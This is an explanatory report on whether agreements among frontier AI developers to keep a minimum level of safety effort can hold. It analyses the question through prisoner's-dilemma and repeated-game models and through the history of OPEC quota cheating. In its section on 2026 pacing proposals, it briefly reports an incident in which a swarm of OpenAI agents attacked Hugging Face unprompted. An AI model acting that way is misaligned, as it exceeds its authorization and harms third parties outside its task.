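# Stability of minimum safety effort agreements among competing AI developers

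## What is a minimum safety effort agreement, and how is it like a cartel?

A minimum safety effort agreement is a deal in which companies competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) each promise to devote at least a set amount of resources to making their systems safe. The resources may be money, staff, time or compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models). Safety work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, researching how to get models to do what their makers intend, monitoring models in use, and protecting them from theft. The shared minimum is the *safety floor*. The companies that matter most here are the *frontier developers*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models at or near the current highest level of capability. A developer commits a *breach* if it does less than the floor requires, openly or in secret.

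Suppose that five frontier developers each promise to devote 20% of their research compute to safety. A developer with 100,000 research chips would then use 20,000 for safety work and 80,000 to make its models more capable. All five may sincerely want this deal, because each would rather have everyone devote the 20% than have nobody do so. But each would also like to move a few thousand of its safety chips back to capabilities work, provided the other four don't do the same.

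AI companies may need an agreement to do safety work even if they all want it done, because competition pushes each of them to do less. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) compare AI with industries where no such agreement seems necessary. Drug companies also want to reach the market first, yet they don't cut testing to nothing. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers keep safety at a tolerable level. These pressures are weaker for AI. Buyers can't inspect a large model for safety, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a big enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay. Safety work also takes time, which matters more if the first company to sell a new kind of system gets most of the reward. So one company cuts its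 safety work to move faster, and its rivals fall behind and cut theirs to catch up.

Being first might not give an AI developer an advantage. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many markets they have done better than the first entrant. To the extent that this holds for AI, a developer gains less by cutting safety effort, and the industry has less need for a minimum safety effort agreement.

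### The temptation to breach

The table illustrates the temptation with two developers instead of five. Each cell gives the developer's earnings for a single quarter, followed by its rival's, using made-up numbers in arbitrary units.

| | Rival complies | Rival breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Developer breaches | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both developers keep to the agreed minimum, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one breaches, it moves its safety compute to capabilities, releases a better model sooner and takes customers from its rival, so it gets 5 and the rival gets 1. If both breach, neither gains an advantage and both sell riskier systems, so each gets 2.

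Each developer does better by breaching, whatever its rival does. If the rival complies, a developer gets 5 by breaching and 3 by complying. If the rival breaches, it gets 2 by breaching and 1 by complying. The rival can reason the same way, so both breach and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to frontier developers, none of which can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

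The table covers only one quarter, but real developers compete again in the next. Askell and colleagues point out that repetition makes such problems easier to solve, because a company that cheats may lose its rivals' cooperation later, and that one-shot tables therefore tend to understate the chances of cooperation. If the later loss outweighs the quick gain, the floor is *self-enforcing*, meaning that each member prefers to keep to it, given how the others will respond, even if no court compels them to.

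### The likeness to a cartel, and its limits

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to limit output or keep prices high so that all of them earn more than they would in open competition. Members of an oil cartel, for example, accept quotas on how many barrels each may pump. Each member profits from the high price that the others' restraint maintains, but could profit more by pumping a little over its own quota and selling at that price. The payoffs have the same structure as before, with barrels in place of chips.

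Developers that agree to a safety floor are in much the same position as members of an oil cartel. Each member forgoes something it would profit from, such as an extra barrel of oil or an extra training run on chips set aside for safety. Cheating is hard to detect, since outsiders struggle to count what an oil producer ships and know even less about how an AI developer divides its chips between projects. Courts don't enforce either kind of agreement. Companies that fix prices can't sue one another over a broken quota, because the quota is generally illegal. AI developers that exchange voluntary promises have no contract to sue on, and they may hesitate to write one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the companies that working with competitors would attract antitrust scrutiny.

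A minimum safety effort agreement differs from a cartel in its purpose. An oil cartel takes money from buyers and gives it to its members, so the public gains when the cartel collapses. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, in which companies fail to cooperate and their customers mostly benefit. Antitrust law exists to protect that kind of competition. A race to the bottom on safety looks more like pollution, where the public suffers when companies fail to cooperate. Developers in a safety agreement would still compete in research and products, but would agree not to compete by cutting safety work below the minimum.

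Developers also share the danger that the safety floor is meant to reduce. An oil producer that cheats reduces the other producers' revenue, but if an AI developer cheats and its system causes a catastrophe, both it and the others may lose their businesses. That ought to make AI developers more willing to keep their promises than oil producers are. However, a cartel's extra revenue goes to its members, whereas most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to people outside the agreement, and a company that thinks only of profit will consider only its own share of that benefit.

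The safety floor's biggest disadvantage compared with an oil cartel's quota is that it sets a minimum for an input whose quality outsiders can hardly judge. A quota caps an output that any buyer can measure, and one barrel of oil is much like another. But an hour of safety compute may go into a hard test that could delay a product or into a routine exercise that everyone knows the model will pass, and both hours count towards the 20%. Askell and colleagues note a related limit of their own model. If an agreement's terms are unclear, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, and a company may fall short unintentionally because it did not foresee the consequences of doing too little safety work. Its rivals must then decide whether to retaliate against something that may not have been a breach.

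### Floors and caps

A minimum safety effort agreement sets a floor, in which developers promise to do at least a certain amount of safety work. Much of the recent writing on AI agreements instead concerns a cap on the speed of capability development. Developers might promise, for example, not to do training runs above a certain size, or not to build a new model until some months after the last one. *Racing* means developing capabilities at full speed, and *pacing* means developing them only as fast as safety advances.

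Developers can make either promise without the other. If the developer with 100,000 research chips buys another 50,000, it can meet the 20% floor with 30,000 and put 120,000 on capabilities, 50% more than before, without breaking its promise. Developers that accept a cap may spend the spare months on marketing rather than safety.

In practice, a floor on safety effort and a cap on capability work interact, because safety and capability research use the same compute and people. Over a few months, a developer's stock of chips and skilled researchers is roughly fixed. Raising the floor from 20% to 40% therefore takes away 20,000 of our developer's 80,000 capability chips, so a demanding floor works as a mild cap. A cap, in turn, leaves chips and staff with less to do in capability research, so the developer gives up less capability research by moving them to safety. For example, late in 2026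 Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model (the first and most expensive stage of building one) by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

Time spent on safety isn't all lost to development. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, which recovered some of the lost time. Safety work can also speed up development a little. Askell and colleagues need to assume only that it does so less than other spending would.

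Only some results from the theory of caps therefore apply to a floor. Those that depend on the temptation to take back resources already set aside should apply, as long as the total stock of resources is fixed. If the floor is set as a percentage of a growing budget, results that depend on everyone slowing down do not apply.

### What favours cooperation

Askell and colleagues define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which is almost the same as keeping to a safety floor. They name five factors that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to something in the payoff table.

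| Factor | Meaning for a safety floor | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer thinks the others likely to comply | the probability *p* that the rival complies |
| Shared upside | Complying together is worth a lot | a higher figure than 3 |
| Low exposure | Complying alone costs little | a higher figure than 1 |
| Low advantage | Breaching alone gains little | a lower figure than 5 |
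| Shared downside | Breaching together is bad for everyone | a lower figure than 2 |

On this account, a developer should comply if its expected payoff from complying exceeds its expected payoff from breaching. With the numbers above, complying yields 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and breaching yields 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Breaching therefore yields 1 + *p* more, whatever the value of *p*. In this single round, the gain from breaching grows as the developer becomes more confident that its rival will comply, and is largest when it is certain.

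Now suppose that customers or a regulator punish a lone breacher, so that its payoff drops from 5 to 2.5. Complying becomes the better choice if *p* is above two thirds. A further half-point change in any one of the four payoffs would lower that threshold to one half, whether mutual compliance rises to 3.5, the lone complier's payoff rises to 1.5, the lone breacher's falls to 2 or mutual breach falls to 1.5. But unless mutual compliance has a higher payoff than breaching alone, no amount of trust makes complying the better choice in a single round. In repeated play, each developer needs to trust that its rival will comply if it complies itself, and will stop if it stops.

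Laws and customers can change these payoffs. Liability for harm makes a lone breach less attractive, and buyers who pay more for safe products reduce the cost of complying alone. Askell and colleagues think companies can do some of this themselves, since each stands to gain from the better outcome, but the precedents they cite are mixed. Responsible Care, a self-regulation scheme in the US chemical industry, has a poorer reputation than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, possibly because the nuclear scheme is backed by a government regulator that can impose meaningful sanctions. Their paper is a conceptual argument with no data on AI companies, so it identifies which quantities matter but doesn't estimate their size.

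### The proposals of 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier developers published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy that akrolsmir saved the same day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The blogger Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

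In the letter, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may need the option to buy time, but each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and the world has no tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop such tools, both technical and governmental. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they do not ask for a stop or a pause. In effect, the signers describe the prisoner's dilemma and ask for a way out of it, but they propose neither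 a floor nor a cap.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September. He had become convinced that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that developers must also slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up. In the terms used here, he wants a cap as well as safety effort. He gave two reasons: AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Pacing, he added, does not mean halting training. It means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm it. He set out three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

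1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. The assessors verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
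2. Democratic coordination. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some useful forms of this are "legally challenging", he writes, and will need government support.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

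Members of a safety floor, like members of a cartel, can cheat unseen, and the embedded evaluators bear directly on this weakness. The common standards in the second step come closest to a safety floor, and Amodei lists them alongside a cap. But his list gives no figure for compute, staff or time, and a standard for how companies test their models is not yet a minimum for how much effort they put in. He wants companies to begin before any law requires it. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says that they "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards", and he expects this to go better with permanent evaluators in place.

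A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), also from September, is closer still to the cartel model. It calls on all frontier developers to establish at once a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that they would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei on the need for pacing, though the full title of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warns that putting it into practice is harder.

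By November Amodei had turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors), and pacing the frontier. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports further details, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor, and safety thresholds that they must meet before advancing further. The waiting period is a cap on speed, while the thresholds set minimums for results rather than effort. On leaving the matter to mutual promises, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in thezvi, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

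## When does keeping to the floor pay better than breaking it?

In a single quarter of the example above, breaking the safety floor always paid more than keeping to it. Over many quarters, the floor is self-enforcing if a developer's later losses from a breach outweigh the quick gain.

### The basic condition

If the same two developers face the same choice every quarter, and each sees afterwards what the other did, they are playing a *repeated game*. Game theorists label the lone breacher's payoff *T*, for temptation (5 in the example), the payoff from mutual compliance *R*, for reward (3), and the payoff from mutual breach *P*, for punishment (2). Here each developer follows the *grim trigger* strategy, which is to comply until someone breaches and never comply again after that.

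Money next quarter is worth less to a developer than money now. The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next quarter's payoff relative to this quarter's. The quarter after next has weight δ², and so on. If both developers always comply, each earns

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If one of them breaches now, it gets *T* once and *P* in every later quarter:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

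Complying is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 2, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or 2/3. A developer that breaks the floor gains 2 once and then loses 1 in every later quarter, so breaking it brings no net gain if all the later quarters together count at least twice as much as the present one.

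| Discount factor | Value of always complying | Value of breaching now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | 9 | 9 |
| 0.80 | 15 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 23 |

The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI partner, uses a temptation payoff of 37, a reward of 30 and a punishment of 17. Compared with mutual cooperation, a player gains only 7 by breaching alone and loses 13 when both breach, so the threshold is low, at 0.35.

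*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) established that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that is better for everyone than a stable outcome of the one-shot game. They do so by threatening to return to that stable outcome permanently if anyone breaches. The threat is credible in the narrow sense that a developer that expects its rival to breach does best by breaching too. It is more doubtful that a real developer would abandon its safety work forever.

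### Patience and the chance of another quarter

The discount factor combines a developer's impatience with the chance that the rivalry will still exist next quarter. Suppose a developer values a guaranteed payoff next quarter at 97% of the same payoff today, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 13% a year, and the rivalry has a 90% chance of continuing each quarter. The discount factor is then 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.873, well above the 2/3 threshold. With the same impatience, breaching would become the better choice only if the chance of continuing fell below about 69% a quarter.

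In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) derive the same product from a model of innovation. In each period an outside inventor wipes out the existing firms with probability ρ, so their effective discount factor is (1 − ρ)δ. The firms have less reason to keep to an agreement because they may not survive long enough to be punished for breaking it.

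A safety floor can therefore hold even if the interaction has only an even chance of lasting a few years. With these payoffs, a 90% chance of continuing each quarter is enough, although it implies only a 66% chance of lasting one year and a 43% chance of lasting two. Whether the floor holds depends on how the chance of another quarter compares with the size of the temptation to break it.

### A known last quarter

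The calculation assumes that nobody knows which quarter will be the last. If both developers know their rivalry will end after eight quarters, both breach in the eighth because they have no future cooperation to lose. In the seventh, each knows that the other will breach in the eighth whatever happens now, so complying gains it nothing later and both breach again. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to every earlier quarter, so the developers never comply, even though they would have done better by cooperating for seven quarters.

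This reasoning cannot start if developers don't know which quarter will be the last, because any quarter may be followed by another in which a developer that breached faces the consequences.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) discusses two exceptions to the unravelling of cooperation in games with a fixed end. First, if the one-shot game has several stable outcomes, players can threaten to finish on a worse one. Second, players may be unsure of each other's motives. If rivals think a developer might value safety for its own sake, it could have reason to protect that reputation until quite late, even if it cares only about profit.

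People in experiments don't stop cooperating straight away either. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses five earlier experiments and adds a new one. Subjects learned to cooperate up to some round and then defect. With experience they first defected earlier, as backward induction predicts, but this shift could be very slow, and in simulations some cooperation survived long after the players had become experienced.

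A safety floor can therefore hold until its expiry date if developers expect to renew the agreement, because a breach in the final quarter could still lose them the next one. A shared belief that the race will be decided by a particular date is a greater threat to the floor, because no renewal would follow.

### Many outcomes besides compliance

Passing the threshold makes compliance possible but does not make it likely, and many other outcomes become possible too. According to the *folk theorem*, if players are patient enough, any feasible set of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium as long as each player gets more than the minimum it can secure whatever the others do. In equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own strategy. The minimum in the example is 2, since a developer can always breach. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version in which the punishments are also worth carrying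 out, for all two-player games and, under a further condition, for games with more players.

Some of these equilibria are bad for safety. The developers might settle on a floor of 5% when they could have sustained 20%. One might breach every third quarter while the other always complies, for average payoffs of about 3.7 and 2.3. Or they might take turns, each complying alone in one quarter and breaching alone in the next. With these payoffs, each would average 3 a quarter, the same as under full compliance, but one of them would always be below the floor. Taking turns is also easier to sustain than full compliance. The developer whose turn it is to comply gets 1 now and 5 next quarter, against 2 in both if it refuses, so it will comply whenever its discount factor is above 1/3.

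Breaching in every quarter also remains an equilibrium at any level of patience, because neither developer gains by complying if it expects the other to breach regardless. Ivaldi and colleagues note, in the case of prices, that theory can identify an industry's possible equilibria but gives little indication of which one will emerge.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same ambiguity in a model of two AI companies. Each chooses how fast to develop capabilities, and developing too far ahead of safety exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. Over a middle range of danger, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both companies earn more by pacing, but neither can get there by slowing down alone, because the result depends on how its rival responds. The model has a cap on speed instead of a floor on safety effort, but the same difficulty applies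 to a floor because it comes from what each company expects the other to do.

A written agreement can help here because it lets each developer know which equilibrium the others intend to play. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) derives a separate critical discount factor for players who can talk before they choose, and finds it useful for predicting cooperation in the laboratory.

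Suppose that a developer's rival either plays the grim trigger or always breaches. At a discount factor of exactly 2/3, complying is worthwhile only if the developer is certain that its rival plays the grim trigger. At 0.75 it needs to think this 50% likely, at 0.8 about 33%, and at 0.873 about 17%. These figures also depend on the payoff from complying alone, which isn't in the formula for the threshold. If that payoff were 0 rather than 1, the developer would need more confidence at every discount factor above 2/3.

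Experimental subjects behave roughly this way. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects, in which a random chance of another round replaced the discount factor. Cooperation fell as the loss from cooperating alone grew, and it became common only where cooperating made sense even for players who were quite unsure their partners would do the same. The chance of another round mattered much more to experienced players. For one set of payoffs, the paper's estimates imply that raising that chance from about 10% to 90% lifts first-round cooperation from 20% to 81% among people playing their fifteenth repeated game, but only from 49% to 62% among people playing their first. Frontier developers are also playing their first, with no chance to practice.

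### The effect of numbers

The standard model of a price cartel shows how the threshold depends on the number of members. In it, *n* firms sell an identical product and share the cartel's profit equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes every customer and earns the whole profit for one period, after which a price war leaves every firm with no profit. With the total profit set to 1, *T* is 1, *R* is 1/*n* and *P* is 0, so the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*.

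| Members | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 |

Each extra member makes cheating more attractive because it shrinks the share a firm earns by staying loyal and adds another rival whose customers the firm could take.

The textbook threshold of 0.8 for five firms doesn't necessarily apply to five AI developers. A price-cutter in the textbook wins the entire market at once, whereas a developer that moves chips from safety to capabilities gets a somewhat better model some months later and wins some customers. If each of the five developers still earned 5 from breaching alone, 3 when all kept to the floor and 2 when all breached, the threshold would stay at 2/3. If a lone breacher took business from all four rivals and earned 8, it would rise to 5/6. The punishment is also milder than in the textbook, which makes breaching more tempting. Mutual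 breach leaves our developers earning 2 each. If it left them with nothing, as the price war does, the threshold for two developers would drop from 2/3 to 0.4.

The textbook model also describes firms that never communicate with each other. Davies and Olczak point out in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* that the model fits tacit collusion more easily than overt collusion, though people often apply it to both. A safety floor would be overt. Tacit collusion does seem to need very few firms. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, studied European merger decisions and found that the Commission saw a risk of it largely in markets with two firms of roughly equal size. However, this is evidence only of what the Commission believed, and five developers with a written agreement would not have to guess at its terms.

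A floor is still harder to sustain with more members, because under a grim trigger a single breach ends compliance for everyone. If each member independently has a 95% chance of complying in a given quarter, the chance of no breach that quarter is 90% with two members but only 77% with five. The condition on the discount factor also has to hold for the least patient member, perhaps one that is running out of money. A price cartel can sometimes keep such a member loyal by giving it a larger share of the market. Developers could offer it a lower floor, but the agreement would then require less safety work from it.

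### How well frontier AI fits

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the cost keeps most others out. Ivaldi and colleagues treat barriers to entry as decisive for collusion, because newcomers reduce the profits that make keeping to an agreement worthwhile. Growth also helps if it doesn't attract newcomers. If all payoffs grow by 5% a quarter, a discount factor of 0.873 has the same effect as one of 0.917, because firms have more to lose later.

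**Frequent interaction.** AI companies release models and change prices often, but they can't always move compute as quickly, because a large training run may tie up chips for months. If each developer fixes its split between safety and capabilities for *k* quarters at a time, a breacher gets the higher payoff for all *k* quarters before its rival can respond, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 2/3. With δ = 0.873 per quarter, the condition holds for a two-quarter commitment (0.762) but narrowly fails for a three-quarter one (0.665). Slow detection of a breach has a similar effect.

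At the other extreme, companies in Fudenberg and Koh's main model can respond instantly, so a company that breaks the agreement gains nothing before its rival follows. Fudenberg and Koh show that a grim trigger sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing gives each company at least as high a payoff as racing, provided the danger is not so great that the threat to race stops being credible. AI developers setting safety budgets are further from instant response than companies changing a price.

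Ivaldi and colleagues call collusion over research and development "very unlikely", because rivals can hardly monitor it, its results are uncertain and it takes a long time. Safety effort is largely research and has all three problems. However, their conclusion concerns firms without an open agreement, and developers that let outsiders inspect their work would partly solve the monitoring problem.

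**Shifting rankings.** The simple game gives both developers the same payoffs every quarter, but AI companies overtake one another. If they merely trade places, the leader has some reason to keep to the floor, since it may soon be behind and want its rivals to show restraint. If a new model can drive a rival out of the market, future payoffs carry less weight. Ivaldi and colleagues show that this raises the threshold for two price-fixing firms from 1/2 to 1/(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is now the chance per period that one of the two makes such an innovation. With ρ at 20%, the threshold is 0.625.

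Changes in who is ahead may also alter how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps instead of 1 and had a higher immediate payoff, but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, the kind of response a grim trigger relies on. They also tended to choose it when they fell behind, which does not help sustain a floor because someone is always behind.

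The result about race position is weaker than the one about opponents. The researchers had planned to test the effects of risk levels and risk preferences, found neither, and looked at race position afterwards. In their full analysis, the effect of position was only just statistically significant, and only if they accounted for each participant's first choice. The participants also had not agreed to a floor that they could break.

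**Large one-off gains.** The condition is hardest to meet in quarters when a developer would gain unusually much from a breach. Ivaldi and colleagues show that price collusion is hardest to sustain at a peak in demand, when a cheat can take the most business and the punishment comes later, when demand is more ordinary. They mention that the US government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among suppliers, because larger and rarer contracts made each one more tempting to win and delayed any retaliation. Larger and rarer AI training runs would weaken a safety floor in the same way. Collusion is also harder to sustain in markets where customers gather around one product, since a firm that gets ahead may keep its lead whatever its rivals do later.

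At a discount factor of 0.873, all the later quarters together count about 6.9 times as much as the present one. Mutual breach lowers a developer's payoff by 1 in each later quarter, so a developer will keep to the floor unless breaching it brings a one-off gain of more than 6.9. The ordinary gain from breaching alone is only 2, so the floor holds. But suppose that the winner of the race will take a prize worth 100 in today's terms, and that breaching this quarter raises a developer's chance of winning it by five percentage points. That adds 5 to the lone breacher's payoff, raising it from 5 to 10. The one-off gain rises from 2 to 7, which is more than 6.9, so the floor fails.

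## How have OPEC and other quota cartels broken down?

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is the best-known attempt to hold rivals to an agreed limit without a court to enforce it. Its members are governments that sell much the same product and meet regularly. Founded in 1960, OPEC has set formal production quotas since 1982. In 2016 its members joined Russia and other producers in a wider group, OPEC+, which had 21 members in November 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026).

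### How quotas work

A quota starts from an estimate of how much oil a country could produce over the long term. Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* (2026) explains that members negotiate a baseline from that estimate and then agree on cuts from the baseline. If everyone cuts by 10%, a country with a baseline of 5 million barrels a day may pump 4.5 million, and one with a baseline of 6 million may pump 5.4 million. Every government therefore has a reason to exaggerate its capacity, even if it plans to keep to its quota.

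OPEC decides by consensus, so each member in effect has a veto, and nobody can fine a country that pumps too much. Some members quietly exceed their quotas and underreport their output, so researchers often prefer outside estimates, such as those of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Other members overproduce openly and promise to make up for it later. Iran, Libya and Venezuela have no quota under recent agreements, according to EIA's *UAE’s exit from OPEC+ reduced the group’s share of crude oil production* (2026).

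### Do the quotas restrain anyone?

In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Jeff Colgan (2014) compared the EIA's monthly production figures with OPEC's quotas from 1982 to 2009. OPEC as a whole produced more than its quotas allowed in 96% of months. Its nine principal members exceeded their quotas by an average of 10%, or 1.8 million barrels a day, which was more than Libya's output in 2009. Even Saudi Arabia, the member with the most to lose from a low price, exceeded its quota in 82% of months. The size of the excess is open to dispute, since the economist James Smith put the average at only 4%, using what appear to be the same data for a different period.

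Overproduction doesn't prove that quotas have no effect, because OPEC may expect some cheating and set quotas low to allow for it. Colgan therefore ran three more tests:

- If quotas matter, output should move when they do. But changes in quotas explained less than 2% of the month-to-month changes in the nine members' combined output.
- Joining OPEC should slow a country's production. On average, output grew at almost the same rate in the five years after joining as in the five years before.
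- Members should use up their reserves more slowly than other producers. Across 42 countries they did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Colgan accounted for reserves per person, investment risk and other factors.

Saudi Arabia came closest to an exception in the last test, which fits the view that it restrains output for its own reasons. Colgan concludes that "OPEC sets easy goals and fails to meet even those".

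Many economists think OPEC holds back oil. Smith describes it as less than a perfect cartel but much more than a group of producers acting independently. Site Selection's *Cause and Cartel Effect* reports research by Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, who studied 13,248 oil fields between 1970 and 2014 and argue that OPEC has pushed production towards places where oil is more expensive to extract. This would be expected if members with cheap oil leave some of it in the ground, although Saudi Arabia alone could account for part of the pattern.

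Colgan's tests can't rule out a modest effect either. Members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6% less than his model predicted for similar countries, a shortfall equal to about 2% of the world market in 2009. He thinks the shortfall was too small to move prices much, even if it was deliberate. On either view, the quotas restrained members far less than OPEC's announcements implied.

### When the enforcer gives up

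In the early 1980s demand for oil fell while producers outside OPEC expanded. Saudi Arabia became the *swing producer*, cutting its own output to hold up the price while other members exceeded their quotas. Its production fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to under 2.5 million by the summer of 1985. The price had slipped as well, so its daily output was worth only about a fifth as much as before.

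Saudi Arabia then reversed course and offered refiners a price that guaranteed them a profit, and its customers came back. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), it more than doubled production in 1986, and prices stayed weak for the rest of the decade. Oil fell from nearly $30 a barrel in late 1985 to around $10 the following summer.

By 1985 Saudi Arabia was in the same position as the lone complier in the payoff table, which does better by breaching too. It had reason to stop limiting its output even if this did not make the other members comply, though the low price also punished them.

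The price war of 2020 began with an open disagreement. As COVID-19 spread and demand for oil collapsed, OPEC proposed on March 6 that OPEC+ cut production by a further 1.5 million barrels a day. Russia refused, partly because earlier cuts had helped American shale producers gain customers. Saudi Arabia slashed its prices the next day and soon announced that it would supply more than 12 million barrels a day in April, up from under 10 million. On March 9 the price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell by about 24%, its steepest one-day fall since the Gulf War of 1991. Five weeks later the same countries agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day, their largest cut ever.

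Cooperation resumed after both episodes, whereas under a grim trigger it never returns. OPEC agreed on new quotas at the end of 1986, and the 2020 price war lasted little more than a month. It is hard to say how much the Saudi retaliation contributed to the 2020 settlement, because demand had collapsed and every producer was desperate for a higher price by then.

### OPEC+ in 2026

OPEC+ now asks members that overproduce to make up for the excess by later producing below their quotas. Four countries filed new schedules for these cuts in January 2026 (Gnana, 2026, *Four Opec+ producers plan to triple compensation cuts by June*). The figures below, in barrels a day, come from Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026).

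| Member | Extra cut promised for December 2025 | Extra cut promised for June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 131,000 | 669,000 |
| Iraq | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| United Arab Emirates | 10,000 | 55,000 |
| Oman | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 267,000 | 829,000 |

Kazakhstan, which had by far the most overproduction to make up for, had put off most of its compensating cuts, and its promise to make them was never very believable. Much of its extra oil came from a Chevron-led consortium's expansion of the Tengiz field. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's energy minister admitted that the country could not yet fully keep to its schedule. Its output fell sharply that December, but OilReview's *OPEC+ посилює компенсаційні скорочення* (2026) attributes the drop to drone attacks on an export terminal and bad winter weather. Colgan had also noticed in older data that when a member produced less than its quota,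 the cause was often a strike or an accident.

The war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, had the same effect on a huge scale. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main export route for Gulf oil. TASS's *OPEC+ countries' output down 1.63 mbd in April* (2026) reports that OPEC+ as a whole produced 9.9 million barrels a day less than planned that month, while Kazakhstan produced 1 million more. If the plan included the compensation cuts Kazakhstan owed for April, about two thirds of its excess came from failing to make them.

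In June the group extended the deadline for members to compensate for overproduction to the end of December, as Qazinform's *7 OPEC+ countries agree to raise oil output by 188,000 bpd* (2026) reports. By the autumn, the compensation schedules were no longer public, according to mosregtoday.ru's *Дефицит, волатильность и компенсации*. UA.News' *Kazakhstan asks OPEC+ to raise its oil capacity assessment* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that Kazakhstan was still about 8% over its quota in October.

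The United Arab Emirates (UAE) instead left both OPEC and OPEC+ on May 1, after almost 60 years in OPEC. *What Does the UAE's Departure Mean for OPEC+?* (Connelly, 2026) explains that the country's quota had lagged behind its growing capacity for years. In 2025 the UAE used only 66% of its capacity on average, compared with 77% for Saudi Arabia and 84% for Kuwait. These figures depend on which capacity estimate is used. The UAE's state oil company claimed a capacity of 4.85 million barrels a day, but the EIA estimated capacity at 4.2 million and output at 3.4 million, which implies that the UAE was using 81%.

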